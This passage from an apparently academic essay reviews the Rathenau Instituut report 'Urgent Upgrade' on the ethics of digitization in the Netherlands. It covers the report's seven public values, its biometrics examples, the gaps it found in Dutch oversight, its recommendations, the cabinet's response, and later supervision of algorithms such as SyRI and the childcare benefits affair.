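Their discussion of ethics leaves out the problem of hidden purposes, although the machine illustrates it well. While the visitor talks to a toy fox, the system sends the conversation to one outside company that manages the fox's memory, and the text of the replies to another that produces the voice. The software also generates "inner thoughts", which the visitor never hears, to decide when the fox should speak.

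## The report "Urgent Upgrade" and its public values

Timmer's essay examined how a resident and a talking house interact. In *Urgent upgrade*, Kool and colleagues responded to a request from the Dutch Senate by considering what a country should do about such technology.

On 23 September 2014, Arda Gerkens, a Socialist Party senator, tabled the motion that led to the report. Senators from five other parties also signed the motion. *Motie van het lid Gerkens c.s* (Gerkens, Franken and colleagues, 2014) predicted that the Internet of Things would connect everything and everyone, and that nobody could stop this. It foresaw opportunities and threats, with social, legal and psychological effects as well as technological ones. It called on the government to ask the Rathenau Instituut whether the country should have a committee to advise on the ethics of digitization.

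The interior ministry forwarded the request a year later. The authors took the motion as a sign of a broader worry that Dutch laws and institutions might not cope with the new technology. They therefore first studied which problems digitization causes and whether existing bodies were dealing with them, and then turned to the committee.

### Eight technologies and seven values

"Urgent Upgrade" covers eight fields its authors expected to shape society in the following years: robots, the Internet of Things, biometrics, persuasive technology, digital platforms such as Uber, virtual and augmented reality, AI, and big data with the algorithms that process it. For each field, they searched the scientific literature from 2010 onwards, combining the name of the technology with words such as "ethics" and "moral". Each search produced about 100 publications, from which they selected the 20 to 40 most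 relevant. They also added examples from the news.

For the part on institutions, Timmer and his colleagues studied policy documents up to October 2016 and reviewed how the Netherlands had dealt with biotechnology, computers, medical research on people and animal experiments. They also consulted 15 experts and other interested people, including Gerkens, two people from the campaign group Privacy First, and their former colleague Frans Brom.

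Searching for a technology together with the word "ethics" mostly turns up papers about its problems, and according to a footnote, the review concentrated on undesirable effects. It is therefore useful for identifying what can go wrong, but it cannot show how often these problems occur.

The same concerns came up for many of the technologies, and the authors grouped them under seven headings. They listed the issues under each heading instead of giving formal definitions:

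- **Privacy** includes control over personal data, freedom from observation at home, and being able to keep thoughts and feelings to oneself.
- **Autonomy** means that people can make their own choices and express themselves without manipulation, and without a device deciding what is good for them.
- **Security** means protection against stolen data and identity fraud, and against physical harm, for example from a hacked pacemaker.
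- **Control of technology** means that people can understand and correct what a system does, and that someone is responsible for it.
- **Human dignity** means that systems do not reduce people to objects or deprive them of skills, work and human contact.
- **Justice**, which the report calls equity and equality, means equal treatment without discrimination, wrongful exclusion or stigma.
- **Balance of power** concerns unfair competition, exploitation, and the hold that companies and governments have over consumers and citizens.

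"Urgent Upgrade" argued that digitization had entered a new phase because systems now act on data as soon as they have analysed it. A smart thermostat measures the temperature, works out what the residents like and turns up the heating. An e-coach similarly measures, analyses and advises. Collecting data mainly threatens privacy, analysing it can lead to discrimination, and acting on it affects autonomy and control. Public debate had centred on data collection since the 1970s.

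### Biometrics as an example

Biometric systems recognise people by physical characteristics such as the face, voice or fingerprints. Some protect privacy. An electronic airport gate, for example, only has to check that the traveller's face matches the photograph stored in the passport. A wine shop could check that a fingerprint belongs to an adult without learning the customer's name.

Other systems identify people. FindFace, an app launched in Russia in 2016, let users photograph a stranger in the street and search for the same face on a social network. Biometric data can also reveal more than identity. An iris scan may show signs of diabetes, and emotion recognition software may expose feelings a person is trying to hide. A system's owners may also use the data for a new purpose, which "Urgent Upgrade" calls function creep. A nightclub in Glasgow scanned fingerprints, supposedly to check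 customers' age and reduce alcohol problems, but it later emerged that the club was also profiling them to make more money.

Biometrics can improve security because the user has to be physically present, which makes fraud with stolen cards and passwords harder. But people cannot replace a stolen fingerprint the way they can replace a password. German hackers copied their defence minister's fingerprint from photographs. In another case, thieves cut off a car owner's finger to get past the fingerprint lock.

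"Urgent Upgrade" illustrates human dignity with the case of an American driver who lost his licence because a face recognition system mistook him for someone else. He needed ten days to prove who he was. About 2% of people have fingerprints that scanners cannot read, for example because of old age or chemotherapy, so a system designed for a standard user shuts them out. On justice, the report warns that a false match can turn an innocent person into a suspect who has to prove their innocence. The suspicion may then stay in a database without the person knowing.

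Kool and colleagues did not discuss biometrics separately under the other three headings, but their examples apply there too. A camera hidden in a mannequin limits shoppers' autonomy because they cannot choose whether to be scanned. The American driver needed an official who could correct the system's mistake, which is a matter of control. The nightclub had power over its customers because it knew far more about them than they knew about what it did with their fingerprints. The headings overlap a great deal, so they work better as a checklist than as separate categories of problems.

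### When values conflict

"Urgent Upgrade" does not rank the public values it lists or give a general rule for weighing them, so a minister cannot use the list alone to decide what to do when two values conflict. For example, security and privacy are both on the list, but face recognition at a railway station might make passengers safer while taking away their anonymity.

The choice of values is also open to dispute. At a parliamentary round table, the media scholar van Dijck (2019, *Rondetafelgesprek Datasamenleving en democratie*) argued that nearly all the public values of a democratic society were under pressure. Van Dijck's examples included accuracy and transparency, neither of which has its own heading in *Urgent upgrade*.

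Better design can sometimes remove a conflict, as in the wine shop. In other cases, "Urgent Upgrade" compared the harms. It cited an estimate that compulsory speed limiters in cars would reduce road deaths in Europe by 20%. Nearly 26,000 people had died on the roads in 2014, so this would save about 5,000 lives a year, a benefit that, according to the report, could justify the loss of freedom. Such comparisons are much harder when nobody can count the harms, for example when a care home saves money by letting a robot feed its residents.

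For such cases the authors relied mainly on public debate and political decisions. The Rathenau Instituut's *Tekort aan democratische controle over digitalisering* (2019), a later brief for parliament, adds that the ethical codes of government and business need backing from democratically made laws and stronger supervision. This is a reasonable answer from an institute whose task is to inform parliament, but it is less useful to a regulator who must decide a case before parliament has settled the matter.

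### Gaps in Dutch oversight

In the second half of the report, the authors examined whether the bodies that advise the government, make policy and supervise companies had addressed the issues in the scientific literature. Among the advisory bodies, the Scientific Council for Government Policy, the Advisory Council on International Affairs, the Council for the Environment and Infrastructure and the Rathenau Instituut had together raised nearly all of them. The authors were partly judging their own employer, and their evidence included their own e-coach study.

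Progress was slower on policy. Ministries and members of parliament dealt mostly with privacy and digital security, and debated other issues mainly after incidents. Campaign groups had similar priorities. Bits of Freedom, Privacy First and the consumers' association were active on privacy, but "Urgent Upgrade" found no established Dutch organisation that started public discussions about AI or robots.

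Supervision was uneven in the same way. *Urgent Upgrade* judged it most developed for privacy and data protection, and less well organised for discrimination, autonomy, human dignity and unequal power. In January 2016, the data protection authority had gained stronger powers to impose fines. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights was the contact point for discrimination, but its strategic plan did not yet mention how technology affects human rights. On unequal power, ACM had begun to look at how companies use personal data to extend their dominance.

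The authors asked who would check whether software discriminates, or whether programs from two suppliers give judges different advice about the same suspect's risk of reoffending. No regulator clearly had that job. Even for privacy, they considered the existing rules insufficient because these relied on consent, which had the problems described in the study of the Internet of Things.

Their look at the past suggested that such gaps can last a long time. Dutch research institutions began setting up committees to review animal experiments in the early 1980s, but the law did not formally establish these committees until 1996.

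### The recommendations

The authors advised against relying on a committee. It could not close the gaps by itself, and ministries and companies might leave difficult issues to it while they waited for its advice. The report had also already done much of the work that a committee would have started with. They proposed five measures instead:

- Several ministries should form a working group to develop a common view of digitization and public values, coordinate policy and study how to protect fundamental rights.
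- Regulators should find out what they can do under their existing powers and agree on who does what. The government should help by setting requirements for the software it buys, such as transparency about how an algorithm works.
- Companies, government and civil society organisations should conclude a "Digitization Agreement" that sets out their responsibilities, including codes of conduct and assessments of a product's ethical effects.
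- The government should start a national debate.
- Both houses of parliament should discuss the subject regularly.

"Urgent Upgrade" argues that not every new technology needs a new law or regulator. When Uber offered rides with drivers who had no taxi licence, the transport inspectorate banned the service under existing rules.

The model for the Digitization Agreement was the Dutch Energy Agreement, in which more than 40 parties committed to reducing energy use. The comparison has a weakness, because a drop in energy use is much easier to measure than an improvement in how a country respects people's dignity. "Urgent Upgrade" argued that companies would benefit too, since public distrust can ruin an innovation. The Senate had blocked two bills on smart energy meters, partly over privacy, which considerably delayed the meters' introduction.

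### The government's response

On 9 February 2017, the interior minister thanked the institute in a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2017), the lower house of parliament. The letter gives that day as the publication date. The cabinet's full response took another 13 months, during which the country held an election and spent most of a year forming a government.

The new interior minister, Ollongren, responded for the cabinet on 9 March 2018 in *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ollongren, 2018). The cabinet agreed that digitization needed a joint approach and announced a working group of several ministries. It planned to raise the data protection authority's annual budget by €5 million in 2018 and another €2 million from 2019, nearly doubling it. It also promised broader public dialogue, commissioned research on algorithms and fundamental rights, and intended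 to ask the Scientific Council for advice on AI and public values. It did not take up the Digitization Agreement.

In the letter, the cabinet also responded to a second Rathenau report, on human rights and robots, which the institute had written for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. The cabinet partly disagreed with this report. The institute had argued that legal systems were often unprepared for the new technologies, but Ollongren replied that fundamental rights also apply online, that their wording is open enough for courts to apply them to new situations, and that the government needed more research before changing the law.

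This response is the best evidence of the reports' influence. The cabinet presented the working group as part of its answer to the institute's concerns. It also planned to include one of the institute's principles, that robots should improve human relationships and not replace them, in its request to the Scientific Council. The council's 2021 report compared AI with electricity and set out five tasks for the government.

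Other measures in the letter had a different origin. The data protection authority's power to impose higher fines and the duty to report data leaks dated from January 2016, a year before *Urgent upgrade*. The cabinet had already announced a national digitization strategy in its coalition agreement. The larger budget for the data protection authority may owe more to the new EU privacy law, which gave the authority more work.

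In June 2018, Van Dam and Van der Molen, two members of the lower house, called for clear principles on privacy, human intervention and other public values in digitization (*Motie van de leden Van Dam en Van der Molen*, 2018). They may have taken the idea from the report, but many people in Dutch politics were talking about public values by then, so the similar language is weak evidence of the report's influence.

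The Rathenau Instituut's *Doelgericht digitaliseren* (2018), a message to parliament, describes a turnaround in the debate, from seeing technology as a gadget that brings progress by itself to discussing the public values that should guide its development. Two of the institute's coordinators (Rathenau Instituut, 2021) attributed the growing awareness to the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy misused Facebook data, and to discrimination by AI and a series of data leaks and hacks.

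### The journal article and later reports

Timmer worked at the institute until March 2017, according to the author notes in *Urgent upgrade*, and so left within weeks of its publication. In 2018 the four authors published a journal article based on the report, with Royakkers first and Timmer second. The article keeps most of the examples, many almost word for word, but arranges them by value instead of by technology. This makes it easier to see, for instance, how televisions and fingerprint scanners threaten privacy differently.

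The article covers six technologies and leaves big data and AI to its conclusion. It has six values instead of seven because control of technology no longer has its own heading, although one passage still lists it. The article reduces the survey of Dutch institutions and the five recommendations to a short summary, which is more critical than the report and describes supervision outside privacy as "hardly organized". The article adds a few ideas, such as the possibility that biometrics will affect how people use their bodies and experience space and time, but no new data.

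The institute continued the work without Timmer. Kool, Dujso and van Est (2018) found in *Directed digitalisation*, a direct follow-up, that the Netherlands had become more aware of the effects of digitization but that government and business needed to act more purposefully. In the *Rathenau Manifesto*, the Rathenau Instituut (2020) turned to augmented reality, virtual reality and voice computers, and set out ten design requirements for the digital society. Kool, Hamer and colleagues (2021) returned to the state of the digital society as a whole in *De stand van digitaal Nederland*, focusing on public control and trust.

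### Supervision of algorithms since 2017

One example in *Urgent Upgrade* was SyRI, a government system that combined data on debts, benefits and education to find people who might be committing fraud. *Urgent Upgrade* noted that the government had followed only some of the data protection authority's and the Senate's criticism of the system. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI because the law behind it did not sufficiently protect private life. Civil society groups had brought the case, so the outcome supports the report's view that such groups need ways to challenge the government, but it is not evidence that the report had an effect.

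Later that year the data protection authority found that the tax administration had used the nationality of people applying for childcare benefits in a discriminatory way. The authority relied on privacy law, which suggests that "Urgent Upgrade" was right that existing powers could cover some of the new problems. The finding came too late for many parents whom the tax administration had wrongly accused of fraud. The affair brought down the government in January 2021, and probably did more than any report to convince politicians that algorithms need supervision.

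Since 2023 a department of the data protection authority has coordinated the supervision of algorithms among Dutch regulators. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that selects job applicants, and requires each member state to appoint supervisors. In 2024 the authority and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure advised the Dutch government to divide this work among existing regulators and have the two of them coordinate it. Kool and colleagues had recommended a similar approach in 2017, but the regulators also had a practical reason to prefer it, since each already knew its own sector.
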